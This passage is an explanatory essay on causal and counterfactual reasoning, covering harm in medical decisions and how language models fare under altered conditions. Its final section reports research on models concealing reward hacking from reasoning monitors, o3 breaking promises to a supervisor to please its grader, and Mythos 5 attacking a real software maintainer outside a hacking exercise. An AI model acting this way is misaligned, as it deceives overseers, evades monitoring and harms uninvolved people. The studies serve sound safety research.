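Some statisticians doubt that avoiding harm requires strict counterfactuals. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had argued that it does, using a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, the drug reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points. Separate records cover men who chose for themselves whether to take it. Mueller and Pearl combined the two sources to prove that 21% of men would die with the drug but survive without it, which they could not have learned from the trial alone.

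Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that this comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the second set of records. They used both sources to estimate the drug's average effect separately for men who would choose it and men who would avoid it. Their results imply these figures.

| Of every 100 men | Deaths if all take the drug | Deaths if none do |
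|---|---|---|
| 70 who would choose the drug | 21 | 70 |
| 30 who would avoid it | 30 | 9 |
| Total | 51 | 79 |

The drug raises deaths from 9 to 30 among the men who would avoid it, which accounts for the 21%. Letting each man follow his own inclination is better than giving everyone the drug, because 30 in 100 die instead of 51.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the agreement is general. For two options and an outcome of life or death, an analysis of average effects detects harm in some group exactly when a counterfactual analysis of the same data does. The theorem covers whether harm occurs, so the two analyses may still describe its extent differently. It also applies only to what data can show. In the example of treatments 1 and 2, neither analysis detects harm in the trial results, and only knowledge of the mechanism distinguishes the treatments.

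That knowledge is most valuable when it leads to a way of telling patients apart. Suppose the hospital develops a test for the allergy. Out of every 100 patients, it can give treatment 2 to the 80 who are not allergic, all of whom survive, and treatment 1 to the 20 who are, of whom 16 survive. This raises the number of survivors from 80 to 96, and the hospital needs to know only what each treatment does in each group. Without the test, harm aversion would not have saved any more patients, because the two treatments have the same overall survival rate.

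### Whether causing a death should count for more

When no test can separate the patients, a decision-maker may still want to give extra weight to deaths that a treatment causes. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how this can go wrong. A player can switch from a gun with a 1 in 6 chance of killing him to one with a 1 in 7 chance. If the spins are independent, then on average, in every 42 games, switching saves 6 players and kills 5 who would otherwise have lived. Someone who gives double weight to the deaths that switching causes, as harm-penalised utility does with λ = 1, gets 6 − 2 × 5 = −4 and refuses the safer gun.

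Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the roulette case with two snakebite antidotes. One fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh who have an unrelated condition. The death rates are the same as with the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whose genes made the old one safe for them. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it can make sense to give harm extra weight here. In the roulette case, they would work out the player's chance of survival with each gun and compare the two, which favours switching. A trial could not show whether a real drug is more like the guns or the antidotes, since both would produce the same death rates.

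Some critics, including the statistician Philip Dawid, regard strict counterfactuals as meaningless where no real hidden trait fixes the outcome. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) offers a compromise that assigns them probabilities even when chance plays a part, as long as the causal model includes every relevant cause. That condition is easiest to establish for systems people have built, such as computer programs, and much harder to establish for patients.

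*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends giving extra weight to harm by proving that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they rank what happens together with what would have happened under the alternatives. The paper reuses the roulette numbers for a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail. Of every 42 people, bail would prevent the rearrest of 6 and cause the rearrest of 5 who would otherwise not have been rearrested. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm by coercion could reasonably refuse to impose bail.

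Comparing more than two options brings another difficulty. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three ways of handling latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 in 6 die (rank 1) | 5 in 6 still have latent disease (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1 in 2 develop extensively resistant disease (rank 2) | 1 in 2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
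| Weak antibiotics | 5 in 6 develop less resistant disease (rank 3) | 1 in 6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so she will then switch back to no treatment. This cycle arises because the rule is based on how many patients lose, regardless of how much they lose. Harm-penalised utility avoids it by measuring the size of each loss and comparing every option with one fixed default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds harm into the training of decision-making systems, focuses mainly on the proportion of people who would do worse under one action than another, though it also defines a measure of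 how much they lose.

Koch and colleagues also explain that a decision-maker can apply a preference about harm using trial data alone only if the preference scores the outcome of each option separately and adds up the scores. This rules out any special penalty for the combination "died with the drug, would have lived without it". With two options, every such preference leads to the same decisions as some ordinary objective that depends only on what happens. With three or more, it can lead to different decisions. A hospital choosing between a drug and no drug therefore gains nothing from strict counterfactuals unless it knows something about the mechanism that its trials cannot show, such as that treatment 1 leaves the disease alone when it fails.

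## How well language models handle altered conditions

Predicting what a new treatment or admissions policy would do requires reasoning about conditions that differ from the usual ones. People increasingly ask language models such questions. Researchers test how well the models handle altered conditions by taking a task that a model does well, changing one assumption, and measuring how far its score falls.

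### Addition in base nine

Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when its total reaches nine instead of ten. In 27 + 62, the right column adds 7 and 2 to make nine, which gives 0 and carries 1. The left column then adds 2, 6 and the carried 1 to make nine again, so the answer is 100. In base ten the answer is 89. A model that knows how to add only has to change the point at which it carries, but one that has memorised base-ten sums will answer 89, which contains a digit that base nine doesn't have.

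The tester has to choose questions whose answers change under the new conditions. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both bases, so a right answer does not show that the model has switched bases.

A good test also checks that the model has understood the changed rule, because otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that the model misread the instruction. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) paired each altered task with a much easier question about the same rule. For base nine, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 28 is 30 in base nine but 29 in base ten, so the answer shows which base the model is using.

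Researchers gave 11 tasks to four language models. These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when asked to reason step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check on the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base nine | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a program does, if lists start at item 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
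| Logical deduction, from premises that defy common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

In the chess test, GPT-4 always gave the new starting squares correctly, but its judgments of the openings were barely better than chance. It could state the changed rule but not apply it, much as models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

Familiarity seems to explain part of the pattern. GPT-4 got 60% of sums right in base eight, which programmers use, but only 39% in base nine, even though nine is closer to ten. When given 16 worked examples, it scored almost 100% in base eight and 88% in base nine. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are out of date, but researchers still use tests of this design.

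### Taxi rides with wrong turns

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the network whose predictions implied impossible streets in Manhattan. The researchers trained small networks, built like language models, only on taxi rides, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes. On new trips, 99% of its routes were valid and 97% were the shortest possible.

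Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the model's chosen turns with other legal ones, as if the driver had taken a wrong turn. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, to 69%. The rides the model had learned from averaged about 38 turns, so about a third of rides would include a forced turn (1 − 0.99³⁸ = 0.32). This suggests that a single wrong turn was usually enough to make the route invalid. The streets had not changed, so a driver with a correct map would have found another way.

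A second network had learned from random routes through the city instead of the shortest ones. It coped far better, with 74% of its routes still valid when the researchers overruled three-quarters of its turns. But the map they reconstructed from its routes also contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside this second network and reached a different conclusion. They found patterns that represented almost every intersection, and good evidence that the network also represented which streets joined them. The network also used these patterns. When the researchers altered its activity to place the taxi next to its destination, the network's next move was often the one that would reach the destination from there.

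On this account, the network had a good map but sometimes misidentified the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so when its signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for a different intersection can become the most active. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made many turns but was still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. Repeated forced turns created this situation. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal, illegal moves became much less likely.

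This explanation of the errors applies only to the second network. The one trained on shortest routes handled detours much worse and may really have lacked a map. Even so, the result shows that a system can represent its subject well and still score poorly under altered conditions.

### New problems under familiar rules

The best models now handle new problems under familiar rules extremely well. Such problems make different demands from base-nine addition, which is a familiar problem under a new rule.

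*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert in the right area could do a typical one in about a day or less. The models could search the web and run programs, but got no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and three weaker models got between 21 and 34. With only 50 problems and one run per model, small differences in score mean little.

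GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either: finding an equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers had at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's other answers wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. Other tests have had similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade physics tests and found that some evaluations were broken and that models had nearly reached the ceiling of the leading ones. A low score can therefore be due to errors in marking as well as in reasoning.

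Language models show the same strength within a single field. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that twelve models scored over 95% on calculations in quantum field theory, the framework physicists use to describe particles and forces.

These results are strong evidence of skill under the known laws of physics. They are also some evidence about altered conditions, because many of the 50 problems adapt a published calculation. In one, the model must redo a calculation about black holes in four dimensions instead of five. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the published paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly.

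Even Claude Opus 5.5 made a mistake of this kind. In one problem, it took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. When Chandra and colleagues ran the same problem without web access, the model used the right data, so finding the related paper had made its answer worse.

The amount of reasoning also matters. Chandra and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, while *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) ran models at their lowest. At that setting, the older GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in 34% of positions, even under the usual rules of chess. A company that runs a model at a low reasoning setting can't assume it will match results obtained at a high one.

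### Changing the conditions of a published result

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Some of its problems require a model to derive a published result in theoretical physics. Others change something in the published theory, such as a symmetry or a boundary condition, and require the model to derive what follows. The model then has to work out which of the original arguments still hold and replace the rest. The table gives the average share of each problem's parts that five models answered correctly without tools.

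| Model | Published results | Changed conditions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 91% | +3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 87% | 83% | −4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 63% | −16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82% | 59% | −23 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84% | 58% | −27 |

The five models score within 9 points of each other on published results, but under changed conditions the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 33 points, and Qwen3.7-Max falls from third place to last. Someone choosing between the models based on their published-result scores would have had little idea of this.

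The size of each drop is uncertain because the two sets contain different problems and a different mix of subjects, and the altered problems usually have more parts. GLM-5.2 gave no final answer to six of the 43 altered problems, which accounts for much of its drop. It scored 69% on the other 37. The researchers also used different interfaces: a chat interface for GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, and a programming interface for the other models' answers to the altered problems.

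Zhang and colleagues gave the models the altered problems again with tools for calculating and searching the literature. Across the problems that models answered both times, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors, such as applying a formula where its assumptions fail, rose from 70 to 75. The settings differed in other ways too, so the tools may not explain the whole change. Still, it makes sense that a calculator would correct a wrong sign but not the use of a formula that no longer applies.

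In all these problems, the question states what has changed. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether models notice a change without being told. The researchers showed them pictures of a chessboard at the start of a game, but with the pieces altered, and asked them to count the pieces. Models that reason before answering were right more than 26% of the time, and the others less than 10%. These models are well over a year old, so newer ones may do better. This task is closer to hospital work than the earlier problems are, because nobody on a ward announces that a patient differs from the usual case.

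### Long chains of consequences

Outside mathematics and physics, a changed condition often has no single correct consequence. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test, WhatIfBench, from 220 questions like "What would have happened if smartphones had never caught on?" They took the questions from websites where people discuss hypothetical science, invented worlds and alternative history. About half concern science and technology, a third concern history and society, and the rest mix the two.

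Because there is no answer key, another language model, GPT-5.4, marks each answer in two ways. It first breaks the answer into claims and checks each causal link between them. For example, an answer might include the claims that without smartphones, fewer people would have had mobile internet, and that ride-hailing apps would have arrived later. The link counts only if it is explicit in the answer that the first leads to the second. GPT-5.4 also scores the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two marks.

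| Model | Causal links | Requirements | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

All six models scored higher for causal links on scientific questions than on historical and social ones. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 73 on the former and 57 on the latter. Among answers with a final score below 60, Wang and colleagues found that the most common fault was a missing or unsupported causal step. Some of these low-scoring answers also drifted from the premise: 15% of GPT-5.5's and at least 30% of every other model's.

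These scores support only limited conclusions. The final scores agree fairly well with those of human markers (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between humans), but the score for causal links measures whether an answer spells out its reasoning, not whether the reasoning is true. A clear account of a false mechanism could do well, and a correct answer that leaves out an obvious step would lose marks. The test also has no version with unaltered premises, so it does not show that changing the premise caused the difficulty. GPT-5.5 might have scored 65 on questions about real history too. GPT-5.5 is also older than GPT-6 Astra, so its score is not the best that models can now achieve.

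WhatIfBench tests something that simpler benchmarks leave out. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note that advanced models already do very well on an older set of what-if questions, each about what would have happened without a single event. They argue that these scores do not show a robust ability, because real situations can involve long histories, several interacting events and unrecorded causes.

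### What a drop in score shows

A model may understand a task even if its score falls under a new rule. People also make mistakes on tasks they understand when the rules change. A British driver in France who knows that traffic keeps to the right may still look the wrong way at a junction out of habit.

Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions when time is short, but expect them to cope given enough time to think and revise. They did not test any people, so this remains a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that an altered task may simply be harder. For example, sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and a musician may have to recall a tune in its usual key before working out a note in another.

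A drop in score under altered conditions can come from a missing concept, interference from a habit, or extra difficulty. In the taxi network's case, the cause could also be a good map combined with poor tracking of position. The score alone is not enough to identify the cause. Wu and colleagues also accept that a model can both reason and recite. In most of their tests, the models and problems with higher scores under the usual rule also had higher scores under the altered one, so some of the skill carried over.

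A small drop is ambiguous too. The model may understand the task, or its training data may have contained the altered version, as probably happened with base eight.

The cause of a drop in performance under changed conditions matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a system than it does to a philosopher. A driver who doesn't know a French traffic rule is as dangerous to a pedestrian as one who forgets it at the junction. Someone relying on the system needs to know how often it will be wrong once conditions change, and a large drop is a warning that it may often be wrong, whatever the cause.

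The starting score matters as well as the drop, because a model that falls from 99% to 90% is still better than one that stays at 60%. How often conditions change also matters. In the physics comparison, Qwen3.7-Max scored 4.6 points more than Kimi K2.6 on published results and 5.8 points less under changed conditions. If those scores carried over to a job, Kimi K2.6 would make fewer mistakes than Qwen3.7-Max only when more than 44% of cases involved a changed condition. If a mistake under changed conditions did twice as much harm as an ordinary one, Kimi K2.6 would be the safer choice once such cases made up 29% of the total.

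The cause of a failure affects how to fix it. Worked examples removed most of GPT-4's errors in base nine, and a colleague in the passenger seat could remind the British driver to look left, but neither kind of help would be enough for a system with no internal model of the task. The cause also affects where to expect more errors, since a system that fails through habit should do worst where the new case looks most like the old one.

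### From test scores to real use

Tests of how models handle altered conditions would be much more useful if models that scored well on them also proved more reliable in real use. The tests can't establish this by themselves, because they score answers to set questions. Someone would have to compare several models' scores with the number of errors each model makes in real use when something changes.

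The three taxi networks that Vafa and colleagues trained are a small version of that experiment. All three scored nearly 100% on an ordinary test of whether the next turn was legal. A stricter test measured whether a network allowed the same onward routes after two different ways of reaching the same intersection. The network trained on random wandering scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. It also handled detours by far the best, so the stricter test identified the most robust network, which the ordinary test had failed to do. This is encouraging, but it involves only three networks in one simulated city.

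Test results justify less confidence in a model when the test differs more from the work the model will do. Zhao and colleagues point out that most tests of causal reasoning in language models draw on news, Wikipedia or general knowledge, and few use clinical records or legal cases. A model's skill at alternative history may be a poor guide to how it will handle a change in hospital policy.

A hospital could write a test by altering its own cases. It might take past pneumonia patients with asthma, tell the model that they will no longer go straight to intensive care, and see whether the model raises its estimate of their risk. That would catch a system that merely repeats the old pattern. But the hospital couldn't mark the answers as precisely as it could mark a sum such as 27 + 62 in base nine, which is 100. Its records can't show how much the risk should rise, so its doctors would have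 to judge.

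## Why a system can explain correctly and still act badly

A hospital can test a language model's answers about altered pneumonia cases, but what happens to patients depends on the model's actions. The fourth step in the argument for trusting systems that understand is that a system that judges correctly will act on its judgment. This is a reasonable but unreliable guess about people, since some doctors who can explain how smoking causes cancer still smoke. Language models can also explain correctly and still act badly. A model may state a rule that it can't apply, or give a sound reason for a decision that something else produced. It may also judge correctly that an action would do harm and take the action anyway.

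### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could correctly explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when they asked about the result. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages of Russian legend that were only fronts.

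A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will give the wrong definition and get every haiku wrong in the same way. A correct definition therefore rules out that mistake.

To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation f of a concept as a rule that marks any statement or example x as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A minimal set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every f in F,

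f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

If every human misunderstanding of a concept would lead to at least one wrong answer on a test, a person who answers every question correctly must understand the concept. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, and so answer every test question correctly but get other questions wrong. Its success on the test would then be much weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. The same problem arises when a model passes the bar exam.

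To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task involving the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
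|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 27% (guessing gives 50%) | 23% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The models might have had a slightly wrong but consistent idea of each concept, or conflicting ideas of it. To find out which, the researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall. GPT-4o did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

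When the researchers made the test slightly longer, so that a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass, the models that passed did only a little better on further examples.

These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of current ones. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes. That is convincing for rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a forum post shows a particular bias, since people may well disagree about that.

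Potemkin understanding, in which a model can define a concept but can't use it, weakens the third step of the argument, that people can tell which systems understand. It doesn't break the link between understanding and action. Counterfactual understanding includes answering what-if questions correctly, so a model that can't use a concept has little understanding of it to act on. Suppose a hospital asks a model why asthma patients in old records died less often from pneumonia. The model may explain the role of intensive care perfectly, since many articles describe the case. That would be weak evidence that it would suspect the same problem if it found that patients with chest pain also died less often.

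### Reasons given and reasons at work

A system's explanation of its own decision is *faithful* if it names what produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation can be hard to detect because it may still be correct about the world. Suppose a model recommends admitting a pneumonia patient and explains, correctly, that her asthma puts her at risk, but it based the recommendation on the length of her referral letter, because doctors in the training cases wrote longer letters about sicker patients. Deleting the asthma from her file would not change the recommendation, but shortening the letter would make the model send her home. A doctor who believed the explanation would expect the model to admit other pneumonia patients with asthma, but it would send them home if their letters were short.

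One can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the factor it names and seeing whether the decision changes. Reading the explanation alone doesn't show whether it would pass this test.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the reasons language models give for their answers are not really explanations. When a user asks for a reason, the model runs again and predicts suitable text, just as it did to produce the answer, without inspecting the calculation behind that answer. If it has no information about that calculation, its explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

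One of Sarkar's examples is a New York lawsuit in which lawyers submitted a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were and could be found in legal databases. This answer was no more reliable than the original citations, because it came from the same process.

Sarkar's argument depends on whether a model has any access to how it reached its answer. Language models are usually designed so that, when writing an explanation, they can draw on some of the internal activity they computed while writing the answer. A faithful explanation may therefore be possible, though nothing guarantees one. Sarkar also cites experiments in which models misreported the reasons for their answers, and these are better evidence than the argument about how models are designed.

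For many purposes, a user doesn't need a faithful explanation. Sarkar points out that if a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mainly needs to know what the formula does, and can check this without knowing how the model came up with it. The same is true of a proof or a computer program, but not of the advice to admit the patient, because the doctor can't check what would have happened if the patient had stayed home.

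Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can be among the causes of the answer, because the model uses it to produce the answer. It may still leave out other causes. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that such reasoning is useful to people who supervise models even if it is not fully faithful. In that study, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model during training and was very effective at catching *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that the developers did not intend.

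Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut may not stop it from taking shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

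If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, these percentages imply the following change.

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. The number of shortcuts the model openly mentioned fell by only about a tenth, so the model seems to have used far fewer words about each one.

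Google's data came from one small training run that was not part of any released model. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. With the penalty, the reasoning still revealed nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end of training. So written reasoning can be useful evidence of why a model acted, but it becomes less useful if training rewards the model for how the reasoning reads.

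### An agent that ran past the coin

A system could give correct and faithful explanations and still act badly because it pursues the wrong goal. The standard example of an AI pursuing the wrong goal is an agent that can't explain anything. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained it to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran past the coin to its old position.

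Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the rewards favored one goal over the other, just as nothing in the factory log showed whether the lever was an indicator or a switch. The agent still knew how to get through a level in the new situation, but that knowledge took it to the wrong place, and a better causal model of running and jumping would only have gotten it there faster.

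*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar problem in language models. Developers train many models by having an automated *grader* score their work. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. The paper calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

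To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one thing and company leaders who want the opposite, while the other's swapped these preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows which party the model follows. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. It identified the right party in most cases, though it sometimes failed to detect a preference for users.

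They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, none of which had received safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| According to the documents, the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
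|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version had broken promises at about the same rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. In one example, the model recalled in its written reasoning that the company's leaders treat any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then noted that the grader would mark an unfinished task as a fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. So the model had the relevant facts about what its developers wanted and acted against their wishes.

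The bottom row of the table shows how a test can mislead. A tester who compared the two versions only when both expected the grader to reward honesty would conclude that the late version was more honest. But the late version was far less honest when it expected a reward for finishing the task.

Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern when the model had to choose whether to falsify a report to regulators. They also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices between users, company leaders and European law changed much less. The growth was clear in two of their four main tests and mixed in the other two. The study doesn't show how far a released model would side with its grader, because released models also go through safety training.

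This kind of training could also make models' explanations less informative. One model in the study answered that it should follow users' wishes because graders would reward that choice. Someone who saw only the choice would have taken it as evidence that the model cared about users.

### The attack on a software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it. AISI found that no real-world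 harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with the company's usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. If it believed this, the attack might have been an honest mistake about the facts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation where nothing the model did could affect anyone. A model on a long task periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.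 They let the model continue from each edited summary, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. The clarifications had changed its answers but not its behaviour. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

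Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

A model that can answer a question correctly may not consider that question while it works. In the runs where models attacked, the written reasoning considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the models could have judged correctly but showed no sign of doing so.

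When models did consider who the maintainer was, they often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a solvable exercise must offer a way in, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 also treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although 2026 was the actual year. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked access to the training data that could confirm this.

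Such reasoning can also mislead supervisors. In a similar incident inside Anthropic, the company found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable. This problem differs from the silent shortcuts at Google. The reasoning may have been faithful, meaning that it did lead to the attack, but still wrong about the world.

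The researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they read its reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
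| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. A model that holds back mainly because an attack looks difficult may go ahead when it looks easy. The explanation for holding back therefore helps predict behaviour in new conditions, provided it is faithful.

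The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, which may mean Anthropic had improved them. But they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, and models that suspected this generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet.

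### Would understanding the task have helped?

A defender of the original argument can reply that these systems didn't understand enough. They knew how to jump, write code or break into networks, but not what their task was for. An agent that understood that the goal in CoinRun was to reach the coin would have gone to it. A model that understood why AISI runs hacking exercises would have known that attacking a stranger defeats their purpose. On this view, the fourth step of the argument still holds.

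The reply is plausible for the CoinRun agent. Nothing in its training distinguished the coin from the end of the level, and there is no reason to think it represented the designers' purpose.

More knowledge of the developers' purpose would not have helped the late version of o3. Its reasoning already included both what the company's leaders wanted and what the grader would reward. It chose what the grader would reward because training had led it to pursue something other than that purpose.

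Mythos 5 is a harder case. It could say that the attack was outside the exercise, so it had at least some grasp of the exercise's limits. But its judgement seems to have changed as it worked. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after each step of the replayed task, it increasingly claimed that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence. It may have understood the situation when asked but lost that understanding by the time it acted.

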